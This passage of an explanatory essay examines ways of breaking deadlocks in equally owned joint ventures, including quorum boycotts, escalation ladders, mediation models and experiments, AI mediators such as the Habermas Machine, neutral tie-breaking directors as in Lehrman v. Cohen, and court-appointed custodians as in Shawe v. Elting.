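Global Gold's majority shareholding did not help either. If a shareholders' meeting failed for lack of a quorum, the company's rules allowed a second one to go ahead with whoever turned up, but only if the directors had called the first. They could not do that without a valid board meeting, so Premraj blocked the shareholders too by staying away from board meetings. The Court of Appeal observed that there might be no way out of such a position without a court's help.

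Consolidated, however, feared that the company's assets would be at risk if the adjourned shareholders' meeting went ahead in March, according to the Royal Court of Jersey's judgment in *Consolidated Resources Armenia v Global Gold Consolidated Resources Limited* (2014). It obtained an injunction that stopped the company from disposing of its assets, and the court later relaxed the injunction to allow ordinary business. Each side also blamed the other for earlier failures to list the company's shares and to sell the company. Boycotting a meeting may be obstruction, but it may also be the only defence for an owner who expects to lose the vote and distrusts the other side.

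The boycott also affected a lawsuit in which Consolidated claimed about $1.67 million from the company under some loan notes. The company did not file an answer. Consolidated argued that nobody had validly appointed lawyers for the company because the board was deadlocked, and then asked the court for a default judgment. The company could not reply partly because Consolidated's own nominee had stayed away from the board, so a default judgment would have let Consolidated benefit from the boycott. The court refused and kept things as they were while it considered the wider dispute.

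Even if Premraj had attended, the casting vote would have been of limited use, because the shareholders' agreement required both directors to approve a long list of matters. The Royal Court remarked that the company could do very little without their joint approval. The case is therefore good evidence that a director's absence can prevent the use of a casting vote, but it does not show that Global Gold would have controlled the company if he had attended.

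Scherer's remedy for boycotts is a second meeting that is valid whoever attends, but this can leave one director in sole charge of the agenda. A narrower rule could make the second meeting valid only for subjects on which the chair already has the casting vote. An owner would then gain nothing by staying away from those decisions, and would keep its veto on the others.

Some owners write the power to stop a meeting into their contract. The European Commission described such an arrangement when it reviewed the equal venture that Liberty Global and Telefónica formed from their British businesses, including Virgin Media and O2. The board has eight directors and needs at least three from each parent for a quorum. A simple majority can then pass a resolution, but only if at least one director from each parent votes for it. A chair's casting vote would not pass a motion that all the other parent's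 directors opposed, because it would still lack a vote from that parent.

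## Escalation ladders and mediation clauses

An escalation ladder passes a dispute to more senior people in fixed steps, each with a time limit. Some ladders then go to mediation. Unlike a casting vote, a ladder leaves both owners' vetoes in place, so it works only if new people, more time or better information lead somebody to change their mind.

### One ladder, from the tied vote to the last day

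Scherer drafted his model clauses for a 50–50 venture between a German and a South African company. He wrote a separate clause for each step and notes that partners can combine some of them. The table joins the clauses into one ladder for Alder and Birch, whose directors tie on 1 March over the new production line. In this example, both sides use all the time they have.

| Step | Who negotiates | Days allowed | Last day |
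|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock notice | Nobody yet; either owner may write to the other | 28 | 29 March |
| Cooling-off period | The same directors | 14 | 12 April |
| First escalation | The chief executives of Alder and Birch | 28 | 10 May |
| Second escalation | The chief executives of their parent companies | 28 | 7 June |
| Mediation | The owners, with a mediator | 42 | 19 July |
| Total | | 140 | |

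For a dispute still unresolved on 19 July, drafters can write the mediation clause to require binding arbitration or to let either owner start a forced buyout by sending a notice.

In this version, nothing happens after the tied vote until one owner sends a written notice stating that there is a deadlock and what it is about. Putting the subject in writing makes it harder to widen the quarrel later. Requiring a notice also gives both owners a chance to decide that the new line is not worth a fight, in which case the motion fails. Scherer describes another version in which the dispute goes to the chief executives automatically. He thinks this gives directors a stronger reason to cooperate, but he would still require a deliberate notice before anything as drastic as a buyout.

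Clauses that work separately can clash when combined. As written, the cooling-off clause lets either owner move to a buyout once the fourteen days are over. If the longer ladder kept that wording, Alder could start a buyout while the chief executives were still talking. The mediation clause gives the owners 28 days from the deadlock notice to agree on a mediator. If they don't, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business body that runs mediations and arbitrations, chooses one. In the timetable above, the 28 days would end on 26 April, six weeks before the mediation was due to start.

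### What each step changes

The cooling-off period only gives the directors more time. They can use it to ask their superiors or an outside expert how much room there is for compromise. This helps more if they voted on their own judgement than if they were following instructions.

Escalation brings new people into a dispute, but Scherer thinks that much of its effect comes earlier, because directors dislike having to report upwards that they could not solve a problem. An escalation ladder may therefore work best when disputes are settled without using it, which also makes its success hard to count. If the dispute does go up, the chief executives may be able to look at it with less bias.

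Foot Anstey's *Joint Ventures*, a guide by a British law firm, recommends escalating deadlocks to senior people who have no day-to-day role in the venture but know enough to understand the issues. Those two qualities don't often go together. A chief executive who has never run the packaging plant will learn about it mostly from a director who is a party to the dispute. Alder's chief executive hears that demand is growing, while Birch's hears that the forecast is inflated. It may help to require the directors to send both chief executives the same short document, listing the facts they agree on and those they dispute.

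The heads of the parent companies probably know even less about the plant, but they have more to trade. If Alder's parent also buys transport from Birch's parent, they could settle the argument about the production line by changing the price of that transport. Smaller owners may have no parent company, and their chief executives may already sit on the venture's board, in which case the same two people would meet at every step.

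An escalation ladder can also include the venture's own advisory or supervisory board, which lawyers in Germany sometimes use as a mediator, according to the German chapter of the guide to which Bakar and colleagues contributed. In Scherer's model company, each owner proposes three of the six supervisory board members, so the board might well split the same way the managers did.

None of these ladders reaches a person with authority over both owners, whereas a ladder inside a single organisation usually does. If the heads of security and operations cannot agree whether an AI agent may take a database offline, they probably share a chief executive who can decide. Escalation would then end the stalemate, but only by giving a third person the final decision, and a ladder whose steps take weeks would be far too slow for an urgent security hole.

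When two chief executives agree, their agreement still has to become a company decision. Under Scherer's clause, they sign a statement of the terms, and the owners must then use their votes and influence to carry it out.

How much the delay costs depends on the default rule. Suppose last year's budget continues during the talks, and the owners would eventually strike the deal that gives Alder $5 million and Birch $9 million over a year. The delay then costs each owner $1 million a year, or about $380,000 over 140 days, which each could bear while holding out. If spending stopped during the dispute, the owners would together lose about $5.4 million over the same period. A long escalation ladder therefore needs a default that keeps the business running.

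### Ladders that end where they began

Some ladders have no binding last step. Law Insider's *Common use of Deadlock Clause in Contracts* reproduces one that appears in four agreements, including some filed by Exco Resources and Harbinger Group. Senior officers from each side have thirty days from a special board meeting to settle the dispute. If they succeed, the board must treat their agreement as its own decision. If they fail, the matter counts as "not approved by the Board", the same result as a tied vote.

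Birch's senior officer knows when the talks begin that refusing leaves last year's budget in place and brings Birch $8 million, just as it did when the directors refused. The officer therefore has no reason to accept less than the directors would have. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, since everyone can see that the last step changes nothing.

The talks can still succeed if the disagreement came from a factual mistake or from the directors' dislike of each other. For example, Birch's directors may have thought the line would earn Birch $4 million, when the figure based on the sales contracts was $9 million. But if the owners understand each other perfectly and want different things, a meeting between more senior people will not help.

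Scherer recommends following mediation with a step that ends the deadlock without everyone's agreement, such as arbitration or an exit. This also changes the earlier talks, because each owner compares an offer with what it expects from the last step. But if the last step is a buyout and Alder is the richer owner, Alder could attend every meeting, agree to nothing and wait for 19 July.

### When courts insist on the steps

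Whether an owner can skip agreed talks and go straight to arbitration depends partly on whether a court will enforce the promise to talk. The High Court judge Teare (2014) considered this in *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Limited*, a dispute over a long-term contract to buy iron ore.

The buyer, Emirates, took less ore than the contract required in the first year and none in the second. Prime Mineral ended the contract in December 2009, claimed about $45.5 million and referred the claim to arbitration in June 2010. Under the contract, the parties first had to try to resolve any dispute "by friendly discussion". If they found no solution "for a continuous period of 4 (four) weeks", the claim could go to arbitration. Emirates argued that the parties had not talked for four continuous weeks and that the arbitrators therefore had no power to hear the claim.

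Teare read the clause differently. The parties had to hold friendly discussions, which might last only a day, and four weeks had to pass without a solution before arbitration could begin. He thought this made commercial sense because a party that owed money could not delay arbitration indefinitely by talking, and a claimant in a hurry would have at least four weeks to consider any offers.

Prime Mineral's more basic argument was that nobody can enforce a promise to negotiate. English law seemed to support it. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had held that a negotiator may walk away in pursuit of its own interests, and that a court cannot police whether it tried hard enough. Later judges had enforced a few clauses with more definite content, including one in *Cable & Wireless v IBM* (2002) that referred disputes to a procedure that a named mediation body would recommend. But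 in *Sul América*, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to mediate that neither named a provider nor set out a process.

Teare nevertheless held that the clause was enforceable. According to Inner Temple Library's *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Ltd* (2014), it mattered that the discussions had to be in good faith and within a limited time, and that the clause was part of an existing contract. Mondaq's *Emirates Trading Agency v Prime Minerals (2014)* explains that he distinguished the mediation cases because parties whose clause provides no mediator and no way of appointing one still have something to agree before they can start, whereas they can hold a friendly discussion straight away.

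Emirates still lost, because Teare found that the parties had talked enough. They had met in Goa in December, February and March, and he thought their discussions could fairly count as lasting four weeks. Establishing this took a court hearing with evidence from the executives who had attended, and the ruling came four years after the arbitration began.

It is unclear how far the decision helps joint ventures. Teare drew on an Australian case in which the New South Wales Court of Appeal enforced a promise to negotiate over a railway contract. That court reasoned that the talks would concern a fixed set of contractual rights, unlike open-ended bargaining over each side's commercial interests. A deadlock over a new production line is much closer to open-ended bargaining. Teare thought the Australian view too narrow, since companies often settle disputes by looking beyond their legal rights.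 His view helps an owner who wants a court to uphold a ladder for business disagreements, but the case before him was a claim for money under a contract.

In 2021 the English court changed who decides whether the parties have followed the steps. SL Mining had brought an arbitration against Sierra Leone, which objected that a three-month period for settlement had not been respected. According to WilmerHale's *Republic of Sierra Leone v SL Mining Ltd* (2021), the court held that skipping a step affects whether a claim is ripe to be heard (admissibility), not whether the arbitrators may hear it at all (jurisdiction). 3VB's *Commercial Court in London clarifies scope of challenges under section 67* reports that Sierra Leone's challenge therefore fell outside the section of the Arbitration Act 1996 it relied on, which covers only jurisdiction. On this approach, the arbitrators would normally have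 the last word on a complaint like the one Emirates made.

The court also found that Sierra Leone's objection was wrong on the facts. It read the three months as a period for settlement, and a party could start arbitration earlier if settlement was objectively out of reach. The judge, quoted by JD Supra, said there was "not a cat's chance in hell" of settlement in this case. An owner who faces a hopeless series of meetings may be able to rely on this, but risks the arbitrators being more optimistic. Courts elsewhere may also disagree. NYU Law's *Finding a ‘cat’s chance in hell’* describes the case law as still rather split, although academic writers firmly favour the English answer.

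Dates and defined events make a ladder easier to enforce, because a court can check whether 28 days have passed since somebody referred a dispute to the chief executives, even if it cannot easily tell whether they "tried" to solve it. But a date may not be enough. In *Wah v Grant Thornton*, one of the cases Teare reviewed, a clause sent partnership disputes to a panel of three board members and barred arbitration for up to a month. The board tried and failed to form a panel, and the judge held that the clause was too vague to enforce.

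### How a mediator can help without any power

A mediator can notice that Birch would accept the new line in return for cheaper haulage, a trade neither side had thought to mention. Teare described this as the mediator's skill. Economists have found a less obvious role for mediators, which depends on their withholding some of what they hear.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, study a model in which one party has information and the other makes the decision. Suppose the right size for the production line, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 thousand boxes a day. Alder knows *θ* because it deals with the customers. Birch chooses the size it will pay for, *y*, and loses (*y* − *θ*)². Alder always wants a line larger than *θ* by a bias *b*, so it loses (*y* − *θ* − *b*)². The two parties cannot pay each other.

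If *b* = 20 and Birch believed whatever number it heard, Alder would add 20 to the truth. Birch would then stop believing exact numbers, but it can still believe a rough statement. Suppose Alder says only whether the right size is below or above 10, and Birch builds 5 or 55 in response. If the right size is exactly 10, Alder wants 30, which is equally far from both options. Alder therefore has no reason to lie on either side of that line. With this message, Birch's root-mean-square error is about 25. With no information, Birch would build 50, and the error would be about 29.

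Now Alder tells a mediator the right size in confidence, and the mediator recommends a size to Birch.

- If the right size is below 20, the mediator recommends 20.
- If it is above 20, the mediator recommends 60 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, and 20 in the remaining case, chosen at random.

The scheme would fail if the mediator never gave a wrong recommendation on purpose. If the mediator recommended 20 only when the right size was below 20, Birch would work out that the right size was 10 on average, and build 10. Alder would expect this and exaggerate. Occasionally recommending 20 at random includes some cases in which the right size is much larger, which raises the average right size behind a recommendation of 20 to exactly 20. Birch then does best to follow the recommendation, and Alder does best to tell the truth.

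No other mediator could do better in this model, but the improvement is modest, from an average miss of about 25 to about 23 for Birch. Several rounds of direct talks can also narrow the gap, but Goltsman and colleagues prove that no finite number of rounds would close it. A third party with the power to bind Birch could reduce the average miss to about 17.

The gain from mediation also depends on how far apart the parties are, and a mediator helps only when *b* is between 12.5 and 50 on this scale. At 12.5 or less, two rounds of direct talks work as well as the best mediator. At 50 or more, nobody can pass on any useful information, and Birch builds 50 whatever it hears. The model has only one decision-maker and one party with a secret, whereas two deadlocked owners each have a veto and usually both have something to hide.

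### Mediation in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a model in which two players, each secretly strong or weak, had to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong player facing a weak one then got all 70, and players of equal strength got 35 each. In a joint venture, the weak player might be an owner who could not afford a long shutdown. That owner would not want to tell the other owner, but might tell a mediator.

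In one version of the game, each player had a 50% chance of being strong. The mediator was a computer whose rules the players knew. If both players said they were weak, it recommended 50–50. If only one said it was strong, it recommended 70–30 in that player's favour five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise. If both said they were strong, it recommended 50–50 half the time and otherwise refused to mediate, which meant a fight.

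The refusals deter bluffing. If everyone else is honest, a weak player expects 43.75 points whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong. The rule also keeps a strong player who receives a 50–50 recommendation from knowing whether the opponent is weak, so that player would expect exactly 50 points from fighting. In theory, the players should reach agreement 87.5% of the time, more often than they could by talking directly.

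The experiment had 144 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, who played both with and without the mediator. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when writing to their opponent and 57% of the time when writing to the computer mediator. When only a third of players were strong, the shares were 30% and 64%. But the players did not reach agreement any more often. The theory requires complete honesty. If even a few of the players who claim to be strong are weak, a strong player who receives a 50–50 recommendation is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and does better by fighting.

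This is only one working paper, and its subjects were students playing for a few dollars, who may behave differently from chief executives. But its design avoids a problem with judging mediation by the share of cases that settle. Parties who agree to mediate are probably more willing to compromise than those who refuse. If 80 out of 100 mediated disputes settle but 75 would have settled anyway, mediation accounts for only five. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with similar people who had no mediator, which Casella and colleagues made.

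In another part of the experiment, participants took turns as the mediator. Weak players were honest with these human mediators in 38% of cases when half the players were strong and in 49% when a third were, both lower than with the computer. This does not show that people make worse mediators, because the human mediators were untrained and the players did not know what rules they would follow. A mediator with a reputation to protect may also find it easier to walk away from talks when necessary. Still, a program whose rules everyone can see has an advantage here.

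### AI mediators

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), does something simpler. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and the system tries to produce a statement that the group will endorse. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one language model drafts possible statements and another predicts how far the participants would endorse each of them. The participants then criticise a draft and the system revises it. More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, which took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the comparison was with statements by human mediators, in a large British study.

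If everyone expressed a preference, 56% means that about five people preferred the AI's text for every four who preferred the human mediator's. That is impressive for a machine, but it shows which text people liked, not whether people with a veto and money at stake would give way.

The system may be more useful in preparing for a decision than in making one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up, borrows a definition from linguistics for the "common ground" that the system looks for, which is the set of propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Finding it can clarify what the parties still disagree about before they vote or negotiate. For example, the heads of security and operations might both accept that the security hole is serious and that three hours offline on a weekday would cost too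 much. They would then only have to argue about which night to do the work.

Critics have mostly questioned the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises several papers from 2025. Volpe argues that seeking consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that designers build in a view of what deliberation is for when they choose training data, targets and methods of combining opinions. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also object that such technical fixes take the politics out of public questions and bypass the bodies that normally mediate between citizens and the state.

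Volpe's objection matters less for a deadlock, because owners who cannot agree on a budget do want to reach agreement. The choice of target matters more. A system that looks for the text two owners are both most likely to endorse may favour whichever of them is harder to please, and so reward stubbornness. It may also find wording so vague that both can sign it and still disagree. Unlike the computer in the experiment, a language model does not follow a short list of published rules, so an owner would have to trust it not to reveal a secret.

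Mediation takes the parties' time even when the AI mediator is good. *Habermolt* notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. These could save two approvers a good deal of time, but if the approvers merely accepted an agreement their representatives had reached, neither would have checked what the AI system was about to do.

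## Neutral directors and court-appointed custodians

A neutral tie-breaker is a person outside both sides whose vote settles a tie. Unlike a mediator, a tie-breaker can end a deadlock even if an owner refuses to move. Owners usually create the role by adding a vote to make the total odd. They can add a board seat, issue a special share whose holder elects an extra director, or name somebody who votes only when there is a tie. Ankura reports that about 20% of joint-venture boards have independent or partly independent directors, who may or may not have a vote.

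### What the extra vote is worth

Suppose Alder and Birch add a neutral fifth director to the packaging plant's board. Each owner still appoints two, so the fifth decides whenever the others split 2–2. Neither owner can now block a meeting by boycotting it, because a quorum is three directors out of five. If Birch's directors stay away, Alder's two can meet with the neutral director and could outvote them, so Birch would do better to attend.

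The neutral's vote changes the bargaining over the new production line. If the neutral backs the line, Alder gets $10 million and Birch gets $4 million. If not, last year's budget continues, and Alder gets $4 million and Birch gets $8 million. The owners can make a deal before the vote. If the neutral is equally likely to vote either way, Alder expects $7 million without a deal and Birch expects $6 million. Agreeing to build the line raises the total from $13 million to $14 million, and they split the extra $1 million equally. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table, in millions of dollars.

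| Chance that the neutral backs the line | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the same as a veto for Birch) | 5 | 9 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 9 | 5 |
| 100% (the same as a casting vote for Alder) | 10 | 4 |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that the neutral sides with Alder is worth $500,000 to Alder and costs Birch the same. An even-handed neutral would therefore cost Birch $2.5 million compared with a veto, so an owner that likes things as they are has good reason to refuse a tie-breaker. Once the owners agree to have one, replacing an even-handed person with one who sides with Alder 80% of the time is worth $1.5 million to Alder on this decision alone. The method of choosing the neutral therefore matters more than any other part of the clause.

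### Four ways to choose the neutral

The simplest method is to agree on a name in advance, while the owners are on good terms and don't know what they will disagree about. AGG's *Slow Dancing in a Burning Room*, an article by an American law firm, gives a sample clause for entertainment ventures. Either owner can call in the named tie-breaker by email. The tie-breaker meets both owners, hears their arguments and gives a written decision that binds them. If the named person will not serve, the owners must agree on another. By then they are already in a dispute, and the owner who benefits from the tie can reject every name. (The article also mentions ventures that settled ties by a coin flip or a paintball battle. A coin at least cannot decline to serve.)

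Such a clause went badly wrong in *Mizrahi v Cohen* (Supreme Court, Kings County, New York, 2012). Ronald Mizrahi, a dentist, and Ezra Cohen, an optometrist related to him by marriage, each owned half of a company that built and owned the Brooklyn building where both had their practices. The lawyer who handled the property purchase wrote their agreement quickly, apparently because the mortgage lender required one. They signed it on the day of the purchase, and Mizrahi testified that he had not read it.

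The agreement required both men to approve every decision that came before the owners. If they tied, either could send the matter to a named rabbi on ten days' notice. If a different rabbi was unavailable or unwilling, "The Safardic Rabbinical Counsel of Flatbush" would name somebody, but the clause didn't say when a dispute would go to this second rabbi.

The building lost money every year after it opened in 2006. Cohen contributed only sporadically and took $230,000 out of the company without Mizrahi's consent. Mizrahi tried to use the tie-breaker clause, but Cohen rejected his demands, saying they did not comply with the agreement. Mizrahi also said that the rabbinical council did not exist.

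The judge did not settle whether it existed, because nobody had asked a court in time to enforce the clause. She thought arbitration might have resolved many of the disagreements and avoided "the disastrous consequences of dissolution". She dissolved the company and warned that both men would lose their offices unless they negotiated a solution. She refused to let Mizrahi buy Cohen out, but an appeal court decided in 2013 that the buyout was appropriate (New York Appellate Digest, *Buyout Upon Dissolution Can Be Ordered by Judge*, 2013), so Cohen might have kept more if he had gone to the rabbi.

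Owners can avoid this by naming several substitutes in order, ending with an institution that has confirmed it will appoint someone. Scherer's mediation clause uses the ICC this way.

In a second method, each side names one person, and those two choose the neutral. This works even after a dispute has begun, and neither owner chooses the neutral directly. But the two nominees can also deadlock, so the method needs a fallback.

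Germany's law for coal and steel companies has an elaborate version. According to juris' *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (1951), the consolidated text of the law, it generally covers companies with more than a thousand employees. The supervisory board normally has eleven members, five from the shareholders' side, five from the employees' side and one neutral. The board had the same make-up in the original version, which German History in Documents and Images' *Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (1951) reproduces. The law sets out the following steps for choosing the neutral:

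1. The other ten members propose a candidate by majority vote. At least three of the five members on each side must agree.
2. If they cannot do so, or the shareholders' meeting does not elect their candidate, the two sides each choose two members of a committee. It has a month to propose three names.
3. The shareholders' meeting should elect one of the three. It can refuse them all only for serious reasons, which it must state, and the committee can ask a higher regional court to review the refusal. If the court finds the refusal unjustified, the meeting must elect one of the three.
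4. If the court accepts the refusal, the committee proposes three more names, and the same rules apply. If the court accepts a second refusal, or the committee proposes nobody, the shareholders' meeting chooses the neutral alone.

Neither side can stop the process by staying away, because the committee can act with two members if the others are absent without a good excuse. But if the shareholders' two committee members reject every name, the committee may produce no list, which would leave the choice to the shareholders. This rule guarantees a result by favouring the shareholders, as does the chair's second vote on the boards of other large German companies. The shareholders still have to choose a neutral who meets the law's tests of independence and might not vote as they hope.

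The owners can also use a strike list. Someone outside the dispute supplies an odd number of candidates, and the owners take turns striking one out until one remains. Suppose there are five candidates, two who lean towards Alder, two towards Birch and one towards neither. If the owners know this, Alder strikes the two who favour Birch, Birch strikes the two who favour Alder, and the neutral candidate remains.

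A strike list therefore selects the middle candidate. If three of the five lean towards Alder, so will the person who remains. It also favours the owner who knows the candidates better. Suppose Alder has dealt with all five people on the balanced list before, but Birch knows none of them and strikes names at random. If Alder goes first, the person who remains will lean towards Alder three times out of four, and never towards Birch.

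A random draw removes this advantage, because knowing the candidates doesn't help. With the balanced pool of five, the neutral would lean towards Alder 40% of the time and Birch 40% of the time. This is fair before the draw, but riskier for any one decision than a strike list between two well-informed owners. The risk is greatest if each owner fills half of the pool, since each will probably choose its friends and the draw becomes a coin flip between two partisans. The owners can reduce the risk by letting either of them reject a name when they set up the pool, before they know what the disputes will be. They can also draw a new person for each dispute, so that one unlucky draw doesn't affect them for years.

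However, an owner with a weak argument may prefer a random draw. When a tied vote defeats a proposal, Alder gains nothing by proposing something that Birch will certainly reject, but a random draw would give Alder some chance of winning and therefore a reason to create a deadlock.

### Giant Food's fifth director

The best-known case about a tie-breaking director is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). N. M. Cohen and Samuel Lehrman founded Giant Food in 1935, and their families held equal amounts of its voting stock. The Cohens' Class AC shares elected two directors, and the Lehrmans' Class AL shares elected the other two.

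Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, and his children quarreled over shares he had given to one of them, Jacob, shortly before his death. Under the settlement, the company bought out Jacob's brothers and sister, which left him with all the Lehrman voting stock and as many votes as the Cohens. In return, the Cohens insisted on a fifth director, because the risk of deadlock would otherwise have continued.

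At the end of 1949, all the stockholders voted to create a third class of stock, Class AD, consisting of a single share with a face value of $10. The holder could elect the fifth director but received no dividends and would get back only the $10 if the company closed. The board issued the share to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer since 1944. In April 1950 he used it to elect himself.

Danzansky attended board meetings regularly for fourteen years and voted on everything that came up. He never had to break a tie, because the two families' directors never deadlocked in that time. From 1959, the company sold non-voting shares to the public and told investors that the only purpose of the AD share was to prevent a deadlock.

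That changed on 1 October 1964. At the annual stockholders' meeting, the Cohens and Danzansky voted to give Danzansky a fifteen-year employment contract at $67,600 a year, just over $1 million in total, and options on 25,000 non-voting shares. Jacob Lehrman voted against. The same day, the board elected Danzansky president by three votes to two, replacing N. M. Cohen, who had been president from the beginning. Both Lehrman directors voted against him, so the three votes must have come from the two Cohen directors and Danzansky himself.

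The record doesn't show whether the Cohens had offered Danzansky the job in return for his vote, or whether both thought he was the right person. Either way, it was a bad sign that he broke the tie in favour of his own appointment.

Lehrman sued in December. The same day, Danzansky resigned as a director and used the AD share to elect Millard West, an investment banker who had once been a Lehrman director. The new board confirmed Danzansky as president. In January 1965, after a review by West and one of the Lehrman directors, it approved his contract with some changes. The choice of West makes it harder to argue that Danzansky acted only for the Cohens, but Danzansky already had the job by then. He also kept the AD share, so the company's president now chose the tie-breaking director.

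Lehrman argued that the AD share had been illegal from the start, and the court rejected each of his arguments.

- **Voting trust.** A voting trust is an arrangement in which stockholders hand their votes to a trustee, and Delaware law then limited it to ten years. Lehrman argued that both families had in effect given some of their votes to Danzansky. The court replied that each family still voted all of its own shares. The new share had diluted their power, as any new voting share does.
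- **Votes without ownership.** Lehrman said that stock with a vote but no real financial interest was against public policy. The court pointed out that Delaware law allowed stock with no vote, and read the same statute as allowing stock with little except a vote.
- **Delegation.** Lehrman argued that the other directors had unlawfully handed their duties to an arbitrator. But the stockholders had created the arrangement unanimously in the company's charter, and the court held that they could decide in this way how to run the business.

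The court distinguished *Abercrombie v. Davies*, an earlier Delaware case about an agreement that required eight directors to send a question to an arbitrator if seven of them could not agree. Only some of the stockholders had made that agreement, and it was not in the company's charter. Owners who want a tie-breaking director in Delaware should therefore put the position in the charter by unanimous vote.

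Lehrman also claimed that Danzansky's appointment breached the agreement between the families and Danzansky's duties to the company. The 1966 appeal did not decide this claim, so the judgment upholds the device as lawful but does not approve how Danzansky used it.

### Pay, tenure and limited powers

Choosing a neutral person is not enough if the job makes them take sides. Danzansky may have been entirely neutral in 1950, but over the next fourteen years he had no fixed term, and nothing prevented him from taking a better job from one of the families.

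The rule for removing Danzansky also gave Lehrman little protection. The company could buy back the AD share for $10, but only if four of the five directors agreed. If Danzansky wanted to stay, all four family directors had to vote to remove him, and the Cohens' directors had no reason to do that once he had sided with them. Requiring both sides to agree prevents one side from removing a neutral just because it lost a vote, but it also protects a neutral who has been unfair.

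Under the German law, a court can remove the neutral only for good cause, at the request of at least three members of the supervisory board. Five Lehrman-side directors could have made that request without the Cohens. The neutral also cannot work for the company, have a substantial economic interest in it, or represent a union or an employers' association, and cannot have held a post with such an organisation in the previous year. These rules might not have excluded a company lawyer like Danzansky in 1950, because a lawyer is not necessarily an employee. They also don't bar the neutral from becoming an executive after leaving the board, which was the reward that mattered at Giant Food. A contract can also ban the neutral from working for either owner or the venture for several years afterwards.

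Reappointment causes a different bias. Suppose the plant pays its neutral $60,000 a year, and either owner can refuse to renew the appointment. A neutral who hopes for five more years has $300,000 at stake. After deciding two disputes for Alder, they have a reason to decide the next one for Birch, whatever its merits. The neutral's vote would then work much like a casting vote that alternates between the owners, and each owner would be tempted to raise disputes when the neutral was due to side with them.

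If only one owner controls the renewal, the neutral director has a reason to please that owner. A single fixed term removes the problem, but the owners must then keep a poor choice until the term ends. The owners should also fix the pay when they appoint the neutral and share it equally. If either of them can delay payment, the neutral's income depends on keeping that owner happy. Arbitrators have a related problem because they depend on parties for future cases.

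An owner has less to gain from winning over a neutral director whose powers are limited. Ankura describes a 50–50 aerospace and defence venture, worth billions of dollars, whose owners disagreed about the scope of the deal. They added an independent director whose only power was to decide whether a business opportunity fell within the venture's agreed scope. The owners kept their vetoes over budgets, managers and strategy.

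A question about scope is easier to answer neutrally than one about strategy, because the director can compare the opportunity with the words of the contract. The answer can still be worth a lot of money, so the director's pay and later jobs matter here too. Alder and Birch could use a similar person if each had a casting vote on its own subjects. That person would decide only whether buying the machine that replaces ten workers is a question of machinery or staffing, and the owner in charge of that subject would then decide whether to buy it.

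### When a court has to step in

If the contract has no method for breaking a deadlock, or its method fails, one of the owners may go to court. Donaldson and colleagues note that most American states have deadlock statutes, which often allow a court to dissolve a deadlocked company. Courts otherwise rarely have this power over a solvent company. Donaldson and colleagues also cite a 2014 survey in which 37% of directors said they had faced a boardroom dispute that threatened the company's survival.

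Judges don't dissolve a company just because its owners disagree. In Mizrahi's case, the court applied a New York test under which a company can be dissolved if its managers are unable or unwilling to let it achieve its purpose, or if carrying on is financially unfeasible. The second condition was true of the Brooklyn building. A request for dissolution can fail if the company has a working tie-breaker. According to JD Supra, a New York court pointed out in 2016 that another company's agreement provided a straightforward way to avoid deadlock, a tie-breaking fifth board member.

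An exit clause does not always prevent a court from ordering dissolution. Haley and Talcott, who owned the land under the Redfin Grill, had an exit clause in their agreement, but Haley sued for dissolution instead of using it. Landeo and Spier explain that both men had personally guaranteed the company's $720,000 bank loan, and that the clause would have left Haley liable for it after he gave up his share. The judge therefore found the clause inadequate. He gave the two men four weeks to submit a plan for dissolving the company and selling the land, and allowed either of them to bid. The clause also did not require an unhappy owner to use it before suing, though a drafter could add that requirement.

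Dissolution suited a company that owned one piece of land, but it can destroy a working business, so a court may instead appoint a custodian, who takes over some of the owners' or directors' powers under its supervision. A well-known example is TransPerfect, which Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, who were once engaged, founded as business students in the 1990s. Elting owned 50%, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%, and the two founders were the only directors and joint chief executives, according to Potter Anderson's *Shawe v. Elting*.

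Shawe and Elting kept the large, valuable company running despite their deadlock. In 2014, Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian to sell it. After a six-day trial, the court found in August 2015 that the two were hopelessly deadlocked as both stockholders and directors. It considered three alternatives and appointed a custodian to sell the company, according to Justia's summary of *Shawe v. Elting*. Shawe appealed, arguing that the court had no power to sell a solvent company and that less drastic measures were available.

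The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision by four votes to one in February 2017. It held that Section 226 of the state's corporation law allows such a sale when deadlocks among both the directors and the stockholders are harming the company, according to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*. The custodian ran a sale process from March to November 2017. In February 2018, the Court of Chancery approved a deal in which Shawe bought Elting's shares, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*.

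The deadlock ended about four years after Elting sued, with Shawe in sole control of the company. Shawe had opposed the custodian throughout, and Elting had tried and failed to keep him out of the auction. Separately, the Supreme Court upheld what Morris James called perhaps the largest award of legal fees as a penalty for misconduct in Delaware's history.

The costs continued after the sale. Dugan, Kirk and Spence (2024), three co-chairs of a Delaware State Bar Association committee, write in *Reminder* that Shawe then sued the custodian and others in several places. The company, which Shawe now owned, had to pay the custodian's court-approved legal costs. It resisted, which led to contempt motions and more fees. The three wrote to defend the state's judges against advertisements by a group aligned with Shawe, so theirs is one side of the story. But it is clear that the company pays for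 the custodian and that an owner who fights the custodian increases the bill.

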